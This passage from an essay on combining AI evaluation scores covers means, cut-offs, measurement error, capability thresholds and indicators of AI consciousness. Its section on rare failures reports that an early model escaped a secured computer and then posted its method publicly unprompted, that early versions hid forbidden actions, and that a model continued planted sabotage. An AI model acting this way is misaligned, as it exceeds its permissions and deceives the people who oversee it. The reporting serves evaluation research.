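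That penalty seems fair only if the low score means what its name suggests. The test counted any change of answer as a failure, even if the tester had not yet suggested a wrong one. Park and Kim also calculated a version that counts only cases in which the model adopted the tester's wrong answer, and Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 0.08 to 0.78. With the other six scores unchanged, switching to this version would roughly double the model's harmonic mean, from 0.31 to about 0.61, but raise its ordinary average only from 0.55 to 0.65. The 0.78 is an upper bound, because the test stopped at the first change of answer, so many conversations ended before the tester suggested a wrong one.

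A model's lowest score may also reflect the hardest test rather than its worst trait. For 26 of the 42 models, the measure that most affected the harmonic mean gave credit only if the model correctly answered every one of three to five questions about an image, and almost any model would look weak on such a measure.

The choice of rule mattered less for the overall ranking. Park and Kim found that the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and the minimum all produced rankings that correlated with theirs at 0.94 or more. Individual models still moved by up to ten places between the arithmetic and harmonic means.

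### The Human Development Index

The best-known switch between combination rules happened in 2010. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) rates nearly every country on health, education and income, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and combines the three into the Human Development Index. Until 2009 it used the arithmetic mean. In 2010 it changed to the geometric mean:

$$\text{HDI} = \left(I_{\text{health}} \times I_{\text{education}} \times I_{\text{income}}\right)^{1/3}$$

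UNDP wanted to stop countries from fully offsetting poor results in one area with good results in another. Zimbabwe, which came last that year, had a life expectancy of 47 years and a national income of $176 per person. It scored about 0.43 for health, 0.52 for education and 0.01 for income. The arithmetic mean of these scores is about 0.32, but the geometric mean, which limits offsetting, is about 0.14.

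The economist Martin Ravallion objected that few users would notice what the new formula implied about the value of a longer life. The index uses the logarithm of income, with a lower limit of $163, and counts life expectancy from 20 years. For a country with income *Y* and life expectancy *L*, one more year of life therefore adds as much to the index as an increase in yearly income of about

$$\frac{Y \ln(Y/163)}{L-20}$$

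Under the new rule, a year of life in Zimbabwe is worth roughly 50 cents per person. An arithmetic mean of the same three scores would have put it at about $18. For a country with an income of $50,000 and a life expectancy of 80, the figures are about $4,800 under the new rule and $5,100 under an arithmetic mean. The new rule thus barely changed the value of a year of life in rich countries but cut it to about a thirty-sixth in the poorest one. Ravallion pointed out that a poor country whose health system was collapsing could still rise in the index with a little economic growth.

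This follows directly from penalising the weakest score. Income was by far Zimbabwe's weakest dimension, so a tiny gain in income outweighed a large loss in health. Anyone who uses the index to judge a country's progress accepts that exchange, even though a defender could fairly reply that the figure is meant to reflect how much a dollar matters to someone with $176 a year, not to put a price on life. Ravallion also argued that a different formula could have limited substitution without such extreme trade-offs.

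A developer who used a geometric mean for AI traits could run into the same problem. A model that scores 8 for honesty, 8 for resistance to flattery and 2 for refusal has a geometric mean of 5.0. If further training raises refusal to 3 but lowers honesty to 6, the geometric mean rises to 5.2, so the change looks like progress, while the arithmetic mean falls from 6 to 5.7. A floor on refusal set above 3 would avoid this exchange, since both versions would fail it.

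### The AGI Score

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a score for artificial general intelligence. Its rule for combining abilities has drawn several objections. The table shows two models' scores on each ability, out of 10.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
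| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the total could mislead. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, and they imagine a system that scores 90% overall but gets no points for memory storage. It would need full marks on the other nine abilities, and it would still have "a form of 'amnesia'". They also describe workarounds developers use that hide these gaps, such as giving models very long inputs to stand in for lasting memory and search tools to make up for unreliable recall. They recommend publishing all ten results alongside the total.

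Taking the minimum, as the engine comparison seems to suggest, would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero. So would a geometric mean, because it multiplies the scores together and each model has at least one zero. Neither rule would reflect GPT-5's improvement from 0 to 7 on reasoning and from 4 to 10 on mathematics. This is a good reason to use a sum for tracking progress.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to find a middle way. He argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, and that a sum lets strength in some domains hide failure in others. Instead of choosing one exponent for the power mean, he averages the results over all exponents from −1 to 1:

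$$\text{AGI}_{\text{AUC}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p \, dp$$

On Fourati's measure, GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%. Raising GPT-5's memory storage score from 0% to 30% would add only 3 points to its arithmetic mean but would raise its score on Fourati's measure to about 55%.

A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive constant. Without this change, GPT-5's memory score of 0% would make its geometric mean 0% instead of the 16% he reports. If he had replaced the zero with 1%, the geometric mean would have been about 39%, and the combined measure about 36% instead of 24%. Evaluators can hardly tell a memory score of 0% from one of 1%, so a measure that moves by 12 points between them is fragile.

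As support, Fourati notes that his scores are close to results on two difficult reasoning benchmarks. GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on one of them, depending on the version, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on the other. This is weak evidence because it covers only two models, each compared with a different benchmark, and a percentage on one test has no fixed relation to a percentage on another.

A harder problem for any strict rule is how finely to divide the abilities. GPT-5 gets 7 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning but zero for one part of it, adaptation, which is the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback. In seven of the ten abilities, it scores zero on at least one part. Fourati recalculates the ability scores with geometric means, which lowers auditory processing from 60% to nearly nothing, and concludes that the original scores are inflated. One could equally conclude that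 a geometric mean becomes useless when the categories are narrow enough, since almost any system will fail at something.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights and to testing each ability only once. He regards intelligence as what philosophers call a homeostatic property cluster, meaning a cluster of abilities and the mechanisms that hold them together under stress. On this view, a system that can't store memories lacks something essential, whereas a slow system can still learn and reason. He therefore proposes weighting abilities by how central they are, judged mainly by how strongly each is associated with general intelligence in humans.

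Reynolds's illustrative weights undermine his own example. They lower memory storage from 10% to 7% and raise reasoning to 14%, which would increase GPT-5's total from 57% to about 64%. He presents these weights as provisional, but any weight below 100% allows other abilities to make up for a missing one. A designer who considers memory essential therefore needs to set a minimum score for it.

Reynolds's second proposal, which is more useful, is to repeat the tests after delays and under changed conditions, then measure whether the profile keeps its shape and whether the system retains what it learned and corrects its mistakes. A single test can't show that a model scoring 70% on reasoning today would score 30% on similar problems tomorrow. The measure of shape is the average correlation between the original and repeated profiles, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A system whose scores all fell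 by half would still get a perfect 1, so the repeated scores would have to be reported too.

The choice of power mean doesn't affect which systems would qualify as generally intelligent under the original definition. A score of 100% requires full marks on all ten abilities, and a system with full marks scores 100% under every power mean. The critics disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues about partial scores, and therefore about how far along current systems are. The deeper dispute is whether these ten abilities define general intelligence. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compared several families of definitions and found that the claim that AGI had already arrived held only under definitions based on task performance.

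### Good averages and rare failures

Averaging scores for one trait over many conversations lets good conversations make up for bad ones, just as adding scores across traits lets strong traits make up for weak ones. This matters most when failures are rare and severe.

In April 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far, by a significant margin, "on essentially every dimension we can measure". It also believed that the model "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any it had released. The company explained this by comparing the model to a mountain guide. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless beginner does, because clients hire the experienced guide for harder climbs in more remote places.

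The two claims are compatible because risk depends on more than a model's tendencies. Expected harm is roughly the number of occasions on which a model could do damage, times the rate at which it misbehaves on them, times the average damage when it does. A behavioural audit mostly measures the rate. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one, but people trust it with twice as many unsupervised tasks and each failure does three times the damage, expected harm triples.

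A stricter combination rule wouldn't have exposed this problem. If a model improves on every dimension, its score goes up under the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and the minimum. (Mythos Preview's improvement had exceptions. In one external test, for example, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue sabotage that the tester had already written into the conversation.) The missing information was about the model's capabilities and how people used it, which trait ratings don't cover.

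The incidents behind the warning were serious. A tester asked an early version to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did so, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. In other cases, early versions took actions they appeared to recognise as forbidden and tried to hide them. Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions, and saw no clear cover-ups by the final version.

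Such events are easy to miss. Anthropic estimated that the cover-ups occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. At a rate of one in 100,000, an audit of 362 conversations, the number per model in Petri 2.0, would have about a 0.4% chance of including one. An evaluator would need around 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance. Audits improve these odds by creating situations that tempt a model to misbehave, but Anthropic admitted that it struggled to imitate, in its own audits, the long sessions on networked computers in which the incidents happened. Reporting the worst conversation as well as the average is sensible for common failures but does little to reveal ones this rare.

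### Passing most criteria and failing most tasks

The lenient and strict rules can give very different results for the same work, as a legal benchmark shows. Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, released its Legal Agent Benchmark in May 2026 with more than 1,200 tasks and over 75,000 grading criteria. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes one task in which an AI agent reviews the documents for a $458 million takeover and drafts a memo for the deal team and board. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues hidden in the files.

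A model completes a task only if it meets every criterion, because a memo that catches eight of ten material risks isn't 80% useful. The deal could collapse over one of the two it missed.

In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model met 92.0% of the criteria but passed only 16.91% of the tasks in full. A typical task has 56 criteria, so a model that fails 8% of them misses four or five. If the misses were spread at random, the model would pass such a task about 1% of the time, and even the shortest tasks, with 23 criteria, only about 15% of the time. The actual pass rate was higher than both of these rates, so the misses must be concentrated in some tasks. A lawyer would want to know which tasks these are, but neither reported figure identifies them.

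Like a minimum, the strict rule can't separate weak models from each other, and under it a difference of a few tasks can change how models rank. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reports a run of 120 private tasks in which 13 of 28 models passed none, although most models met a majority of the criteria. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reports that by November the best model, Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3% of the criteria but passed 27.1% of the tasks. Muse Ember came fifth on criteria but second on full tasks, with 25.0%. On 120 tasks, the gap between their pass rates is two or three tasks, too few to show that one model is better.

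Errors in the rubric also affect scores far more under the strict rule. Before the November results, Harvey removed 17 criteria from the private set because no model could have met them. If the private tasks have about as many criteria as the public ones, that was around a quarter of a percent of the total, too few to change the share of criteria a model meets by much. But under the strict rule, a single impossible criterion makes the whole task impossible to pass. If the 17 were in different tasks, no model could have passed 14% of the benchmark.

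The argument about the takeover memo justifies requiring every criterion that a client's decision could depend on, but it doesn't obviously justify requiring all 57, about six for each hidden issue. A rubric could combine a floor with a mean by requiring every critical criterion and averaging the rest. Lawyers would have to sort more than 75,000 criteria first, and some would disagree about which are critical.

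## What a cut-off does to a score

With a cut-off of 7, all three models in the running example pass. If the judge lowers any one of Model A's ratings by one point on its ten-step rubric, A's average drops from 7 to 6.67 and its label changes from "approved" to "rejected". The labels also hide much larger differences. A model that averages 10 gets the same "approved" label as one that averages 7, and a model that averages 2 gets the same "rejected" label as one that averages 6.9.

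Developers still need a cut-off. How often it leads to a wrong decision depends on how many systems score close to it and how precisely the evaluator can measure them.

### Measurement error near the line

Psychologists describe the precision of a score with the standard error of measurement, the typical distance between the score a system gets and its true score, meaning the average it would get over endless repetitions of the test. With a standard deviation *SD* across systems and a reliability *r*, it is

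$$\text{SEM} = SD\sqrt{1-r}$$

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.84, which many test users would consider good. The standard error is 10 × √0.16, or 4 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, a system whose true score is 2 points below the cut-off will pass 31% of the time. A system 10 points below will pass less than 1% of the time, so nearly all the mistakes involve systems near the cut-off.

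Retesting can make this better or worse. If a developer may test the same system five times and keep the best result, the system that is 2 points below the cut-off passes at least once 84% of the time, even if nobody is trying to game the cut-off. If the evaluator averages the five results instead, it passes 13% of the time. If a system must pass all five tests, one that is 2 points above the cut-off passes only 16% of the time. These figures assume that errors are independent between tests. An AI judge that is too lenient toward a polished style will be too lenient in every test, and averaging won't remove that error.

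### False passes and false fails

An evaluator can guard against false passes by setting the pass mark above the level it considers acceptable. In the example above, raising the mark by 4.6 points cuts the pass rate of the system that is 2 points too low from 31% to 5%. But a system that is 5 points above the acceptable level now passes only 54% of the time.

Whether that is a good trade depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a system with a given score is unacceptable. Approving it has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a false pass, and rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false fail. Approval is the cheaper choice when

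$$p < \frac{\text{cost of a false fail}}{\text{cost of a false pass} + \text{cost of a false fail}}$$

If a false pass is ten times as bad as a false fail, the evaluator should approve a system only when the probability that it is unacceptable is below 1/11, or about 9%. That probability depends partly on the base rate, the share of tested systems that are unacceptable.

Doctors make this kind of choice with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire on which patients rate nine symptoms of depression from 0 to 3. The total runs from 0 to 27, and the usual cut-off is 10. Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams reported in *The PHQ-9* (2001) that this cut-off identified 88% of patients with major depression and correctly cleared 88% of those without it. A cut-off of 15 identified only 68% but cleared 95%. The table applies these rates to 1,000 patients in two imaginary clinics.

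| Patients with depression | Cut-off | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 12 | 108 |
| 10% | 15 | 32 | 45 |
| 30% | 10 | 36 | 84 |
| 30% | 15 | 96 | 35 |

In the clinic where depression is less common, moving the cut-off from 10 to 15 prevents 63 false alarms and adds 20 missed cases. That is worthwhile if a missed case is less than about three times as bad as a false alarm. In the other clinic, the same move prevents 49 false alarms and adds 60 missed cases, so it is worthwhile only if a missed case is less bad than a false alarm. The clinics could therefore need different cut-offs even if they agreed on how bad each error is.

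A cut-off that works well for screening can still give a misleading count of how many people have a condition. Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2020) pooled 44 studies in *Patient Health Questionnaire-9 scores do not accurately estimate depression prevalence*. About 25% of participants scored at or above the cut-off of 10, but diagnostic interviews found major depression in only 12%. Most participants did not have major depression, so false positives among them outnumbered the missed cases.

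Rare misconduct by an AI model is even easier to overcount. If a model lies in one conversation in a thousand, and a judge catches every lie but wrongly flags 1% of the honest conversations, the measured rate of lying will be about eleven times the true rate.

### IQ limits for execution

In the United States, a few IQ points can affect whether a state may execute someone. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled that executing people with an intellectual disability is unconstitutional. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026), the Court left it to the states to decide who qualifies, but referred to medical definitions with three criteria: low intellectual functioning, significant limitations in everyday skills, and onset before age 18. For the first criterion, states such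 as Alabama and Florida chose an IQ of 70 or below. A score of 70 is two standard deviations below the average of 100.

Florida applied its limit strictly, so a prisoner with no IQ score of 70 or below could not present further evidence of disability. Freddie Hall had seven valid scores, all between 71 and 80. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down Florida's rule, writing that intellectual disability is "a condition, not a number", and required courts to account for the standard error. In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), it held that the Texas court had to go on to consider the prisoner's everyday skills because his score of 74 had an error range of 69 to 79.

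Neither ruling explained how to combine several scores. That question reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Hamm v. Smith* (2026). Alabama had sentenced Joseph Smith to death for murder. He had scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. A federal trial court called it a "close case", also considered his everyday skills, and concluded that he was intellectually disabled. An appeals court agreed. In May 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed Alabama's challenge without answering the question, so the decision in Smith's favour stood.

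Justice Samuel Alito dissented, partly because the appeals court had at first relied on the low end of the error range for Smith's lowest score, 72 minus 3. His objection to that method is sound. Suppose a man has a true IQ of 75, and each test has a standard error of 3. The range from one test will reach down to 70 about 25% of the time. If he takes five tests and the court looks only at the lowest result, the chance rises to 77%. The more often someone takes the test, the more likely he is to qualify by chance, which is the best-of-five problem in reverse.

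Alito listed several methods that he considered reasonable, including the median of the scores and a composite score. Smith's median is 74, which would allow a court to reject his claim. The composite could lead to a different answer. Psychologists calculate it by asking how rare a whole set of results is in the population, and scoring far below average on five tests is rarer than doing so on one. For *k* tests that all correlate at *r* and have a mean score of *m*, the composite is

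$$100 - \frac{100-m}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1+(k-1)r}{k}}}$$

Smith's mean is 74.6. If each test has an independent error of 3 points, the 95% range for the mean is 72.0 to 77.2, entirely above 70. If the tests correlate at 0.8, a plausible figure for different IQ tests, his composite is 72.3, with a range of 69.4 to 75.2. Alito would let courts deny a claim on the composite if its entire range is above 70. On these assumptions the range includes 70, and it would be entirely above 70 only if the tests correlated above about 0.84. Two methods that Alito accepts could therefore lead to opposite outcomes for the same five scores.

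Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who supported the dismissal, pointed out that no expert in the case had used a formula to combine the scores. All three experts, including Alabama's, weighed the scores together with other evidence, and they disagreed. The other evidence was mixed too. Smith's lawyers said he read at a fourth-grade level at the time of the crime, according to PBS's *Supreme Court dismisses Alabama's bid to execute inmate with borderline intellectual disability*. A later test put him at an eleventh-grade reading level.

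Much of the disagreement is about the burden of proof. Alabama requires a prisoner to show that his IQ is probably 70 or below. The appeals court upheld the finding of disability partly because Smith's IQ *could* be that low. With scores this close to 70, the choice between those standards can matter more than any of the five tests.

### Setting a pass mark with a panel

Professional examiners often set pass marks by a method that the psychometrician William Angoff described in 1971. They ask a panel of experts to imagine a borderline candidate, one just good enough to pass. For each question, every expert estimates the probability that this candidate would answer correctly. The sum of an expert's estimates is the score that expert expects the candidate to get, and the pass mark is the average of these sums across the panel. In many versions, the panel discusses its estimates, looks at how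 real candidates did, and revises them.

A panel could do the same for refusal of harmful requests. Suppose a test has four types of request, from blatant to well disguised, and three experts estimate how often a barely acceptable model would refuse each type.

| Expert | Blatant | Indirect | Disguised | Well disguised | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 80% | 70% | 86% |
| 2 | 95% | 90% | 70% | 60% | 79% |
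| 3 | 100% | 95% | 90% | 80% | 91% |

The pass mark would be about 85%. The method adjusts for difficulty, so a panel would set a lower mark for a test full of well-disguised requests. It also shows how much the experts disagree. A model that refuses 82% of requests would pass under the second expert's standard but fail under the other two.

The method's weak point is that panelists must estimate probabilities for an imaginary candidate. In 1993 a panel of the National Academy of Education called the method "fundamentally flawed" for setting achievement levels in American schools, mainly because people are poor at making such estimates. Defenders replied that panels reach reasonable and repeatable results after training and discussion. The estimates would be even harder to make for AI models, because few experts have seen enough borderline models to know how one behaves. Still, the method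 has the advantage that the panel must decide what counts as good enough before anyone knows which models will pass.

### What splitting a scale throws away

Researchers also split scores when no decision requires it, for instance by sorting people into "high" and "low" groups at the median. *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) examines the effects. If two normally distributed measures correlate, splitting one of them at the median multiplies the correlation by √(2/π), or about 0.80. A correlation of 0.50 falls to 0.40, and the share of variance that one measure explains in the other falls from 25% to 16%. A researcher would then need roughly 50% more cases to detect the relationship as reliably as before.

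The loss is greater for lopsided splits, which are common in safety testing. If only the bottom 10% fail, the correlation of 0.50 falls to 0.29.

Splitting a score at a cut-off can also make a false relationship appear. Suppose honest models get fewer complaints from users, refusal has no effect on complaints, and honesty and refusal are correlated. An analyst who knows the full honesty scores will find that refusal doesn't help predict complaints. If the analyst knows only whether each model passed or failed on honesty, refusal will seem to affect complaints, because a model's refusal score then gives extra information about how honest it is.

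MacCallum and colleagues allowed for exceptions. A split is reasonable if it follows a real division between types, or if a large share of cases are at one extreme, as with the number of cigarettes people smoke in a day. A dangerous behaviour that most models never show might also justify a split. There is seldom a good reason to record only a pass or fail for an average of many ratings, such as the composites in the running example, since an evaluator can announce the decision and still keep the score.

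### Gradual progress that looks sudden

All-or-nothing scoring can also make AI progress look faster or slower than it is. Suppose a task has ten independent steps, and a model must get every one right.

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The model improves steadily on each step, but someone who sees only the right-hand column would report that it could barely do the task and then suddenly learned it.

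This effect was at the centre of a dispute about "emergent abilities". Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) used the term in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* for abilities that small models lack and larger ones have. In many of their examples, performance stayed near zero or near chance as models grew, then rose sharply. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) responded with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They took arithmetic problems on which OpenAI's GPT-3 models had seemed to improve suddenly and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, which made the curves smooth. When they used more test questions, even the smaller models did better than chance. In a large collection of published tests, more than 92% of the apparent jumps appeared under two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only if the model ranks the right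 option first.

Jason Wei replied that for many tasks people care about the exact answer, and a sum that is off by one digit is still wrong. This is a fair point about usefulness, but it doesn't show that anything changed abruptly inside the models. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence for real jumps. On some tests, models stayed at chance until their general error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even under continuous scoring. Schaeffer and several colleagues later found that multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because they depend on how much probability a model gives to the specific wrong answers offered. The scoring rule therefore explains many of the early examples but not every jump.

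In safety testing, partial credit gives earlier warning. Anthropic published a system card in September 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. In one of its tests, ExploitBench, a model tries to attack known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The test awards up to 16 flags for progress toward full control, rather than recording only whether an attack succeeds. Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.8 flags.

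Another test in the same card works in the opposite way. It checks whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past DNA manufacturers' screening systems. The lower of its two alarm levels requires a model to meet all five criteria for all ten target viruses using at least one method. Mythos 5.1 succeeded on one of the ten. Every model got full marks on two of the criteria, so the result depends on the other three. If a future model using a single method met each of those three 90% of the time, independently, it would succeed on 73% of the viruses but have only a 4% chance of succeeding on all ten. A model is therefore unlikely to trigger an alarm like this until it is almost perfect.

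### Capability thresholds in practice

Developers also set cut-offs for dangerous capabilities and tie safeguards to them. Anthropic describes its thresholds in words. For example, a model reaches the higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon. No single test measures that, so the company runs several and sets a score on each that counts as "notable capability".

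| Test | Mark | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning how to acquire a virus, two tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average, 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Designing RNA sequences | 75th percentile of 57 human participants | Above the mark |
| Predicting which virus shells assemble | Score of a specialised protein model | Above the mark |

The two virology tests concern a lower threshold, which covers help with known weapons. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident that a model has reached that threshold, but it treats Mythos 5.1 as if it had. The RNA and virus-shell tests concern the higher threshold, which Anthropic decided the model does not reach, although it passed both marks. Anthropic regards these tests as early indicators that are "necessary but insufficient", and gave more weight to the judgments of people who had worked with the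 model. Experts rated the model's help on a scale of 0 to 4, and none gave it a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. They found that it rarely offered new ideas, reassured users about real obstacles, and sometimes misreported the findings of published studies.

One exercise gave evidence against the experts' criticisms. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, designed defences against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic accepted that generalists had largely overcome the expertise gap in this scenario. It still had to use judgement, because no formula would have settled how much one exercise about crops should count against the criticisms.

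Anthropic also uses a composite score as supporting evidence when deciding whether AI has begun to automate AI research. Its threshold is a model that can replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which it assesses by looking for a sustained doubling of pace. On the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98, with a 95% range from 158.20 to 169.00. Its predecessor, Mythos 5, scored 159.46. The difference of 2.5 points is small compared with the ranges, which are 9 to 11 points wide, so a fixed cut-off at 160 would have been a poor way to separate the two models.

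Anthropic used the index to look for a change in the trend instead. Mythos 5.1 lies above the line fitted to models before April 2026, by about the same margin as other recent models of its class. The company concluded that there had been a single upward shift in April and no lasting increase in the rate of improvement, though five months of data can't firmly distinguish the two. Anthropic relied most on the judgment of its own staff, who had used the model daily and didn't find it close to replacing them, especially the senior researchers. METR, an independent evaluator, also judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

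### The inconclusive result

Political manipulation is the hardest case in the card. Anthropic's Tier 2 threshold is a model that can run a deceptive influence campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and can win people's trust and change their beliefs without their noticing. To test this, Anthropic removed much of the model's training to refuse harmful requests and placed the model in a simulated set of social networks. In one scenario, the model had to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting. In the other, it had to inflame divisions within a country. Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at the highest difficulty.

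Mythos 5.1 had median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, compared with 24.0 and 23.5 for Mythos 5. These scores fall within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but the company classed the result as inconclusive for two reasons. The model was at or near the test's ceiling, so the test no longer clearly distinguished levels of ability around the threshold. Claude also simulated the targets of the campaign, so the test couldn't show whether real people would come to trust the model or keep their changed beliefs.

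The use of simulated people is a good reason for doubt, because a threshold defined by effects on humans needs evidence about humans, and an AI system may be much easier to persuade than a person. The test's ceiling is a weaker reason, because a model that scores close to the maximum may be more capable than the test can measure.

If a low score would have counted as evidence that the model was below Tier 2, a high score has to count as evidence that it isn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator starts with a 30% probability that the model has reached the threshold. A model that has reached it would score this high 95% of the time, and one that hasn't would do so 50% of the time, because the simulated users are gullible. The high score raises the probability to 45%, whereas a low score would have reduced it to 4%. The high score is inconclusive, but it can still matter. If wrongly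 treating a model as safe is ten times as bad as wrongly treating it as dangerous, 45% is far above the 9% limit worked out earlier.

A rigid cut-off would treat a virology score of 0.79 as safe and 0.81 as dangerous, although a rerun could easily reverse the two results. It would also force a developer that couldn't revise its tests to keep acting on ones it had come to distrust. Anthropic, for example, plans to retire the DNA-screening test because it doubts that a high score means the designs would work.

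Letting a company interpret test results after seeing them is risky when it has a product to release. Recent models have beaten the best human results on many of Anthropic's automated AI research tasks, and the company no longer runs those tasks for this decision. Dropping a test is defensible when every new model passes it, since it can't tell them apart. But if the company drops every test that models pass, no result will ever count as crossing a threshold. Outsiders also can't fully check the judgement that replaces the tests, because Anthropic has redacted many of its internal measures of research speed as sensitive.

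Developers can keep most of the flexibility and limit this risk by deciding beforehand what would count against them. Anthropic does this in one place. It expects any model that could replace its research staff to score at least 85% on a test built from real problems its engineers had solved, so a lower score is evidence against replacement whatever else happens. It could also announce in advance which test result would make it treat a model as Tier 2.

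It could also decide in advance what to do when the evidence is unclear. For biology, Anthropic kept the lower label for Mythos 5.1 but restricted access to some of its research abilities, so it didn't have to be certain about the threshold before adding safeguards. For manipulation, it reported that the fully trained model refused both scenarios, and that it was strengthening its safeguards while it built a more realistic test. It didn't commit to treating the model as Tier 2 in the meantime.

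## Scores for AI consciousness and moral status

Researchers could check the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire against diagnostic interviews, but they have no comparable check for AI consciousness. Here, a system is conscious if it has subjective experience, meaning that it feels like something to be that system. Nobody has established whether any AI system is conscious without relying on a theory of consciousness.

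In *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*, Koch (2026) explains why an estimate of AI consciousness can follow correctly from its assumptions without anyone being able to test the number or the weights behind it. Probabilities are well calibrated if about 20% of the systems given a probability of 20% turn out to be conscious, and likewise for every other value. Checking this requires finding out which systems are conscious.

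People want the number anyway because a conscious system may have moral status, meaning that it matters morally for its own sake.

### Indicators from rival theories

Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, proposed assessing a system for consciousness by how it works instead of how it behaves, since developers can train a model to imitate human behaviour. They took 14 indicators from scientific theories of consciousness and work on agency and the body.

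| Source | Indicators | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent processing theory | 2 | Perception modules that process their input in loops |
| Global workspace theory | 4 | A shared workspace whose contents reach every module |
| Higher-order theories | 4 | Monitoring that separates reliable perceptions from noise |
| Attention schema theory | 1 | A model of the system's own attention that helps control it |
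| Predictive processing | 1 | Perception modules that use predictive coding |
| Agency and embodiment | 2 | Learning from feedback in order to pursue goals |

Each indicator is necessary for consciousness according to at least one theory, and some groups of indicators are jointly sufficient according to some theories. Butlin and colleagues concluded that a system with more indicators is more likely to be conscious, and that no system they examined was a strong candidate.

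Adding up these indicators can mislead because they come from theories that disagree about what consciousness is. Suppose, for simplicity, that each theory counts a system as conscious if and only if it has every indicator on that theory's list. One system has all four workspace indicators and no others. Another has one indicator from recurrent processing, three from the workspace theory and three from the higher-order theories. The second system scores seven and the first scores four, yet no theory counts the second as conscious, while the first is conscious if the workspace theory is true. Someone who gives that theory a 30% chance of being true should give the first system a 30% chance of being conscious and the second 0%.

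A plain count also gives workspace theory four times the weight of attention schema theory because its list is longer. The builder can't avoid this problem by treating the score as formative, so that it defines the trait instead of measuring it. A standards body can define usability as it chooses, but whether a system feels pain isn't a matter of definition.

The count is a better rough signal than this example suggests, because the theories are unfinished and a system with most of a theory's indicators might satisfy a corrected version of it. Butlin and colleagues also tell assessors to consider how closely a system's functions match the theory, how good the evidence for the theory is, and how far they accept computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. The method takes this view as a working hypothesis, so a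 critic who thinks consciousness requires living tissue can accept that a system has all 14 indicators and still deny that it is conscious.

A 2025 follow-up by Butlin, Long and others made the role of probability more explicit. As Koch describes it, each indicator changes the probability that a system is conscious, by the usual rule for updating on evidence:

$$\text{odds after the evidence} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{indicator} \mid \text{conscious})}{P(\text{indicator} \mid \text{not conscious})}$$

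Nobody can measure the numerator or denominator of this likelihood ratio for AI systems, so assessors borrow the ratio from theories that scientists developed mainly by studying humans and other animals. Koch objects that even perfect evidence from animals wouldn't show that the same relation between indicators and experience holds in software. He suggests testing whether indicators behave consistently across lab-grown neurons, hybrids of tissue and machine, and brain-like chips. Inconsistent results would weaken the case for applying the borrowed ratio to AI, but consistent results still wouldn't show that the indicators track experience.

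### How the Digital Consciousness Model works

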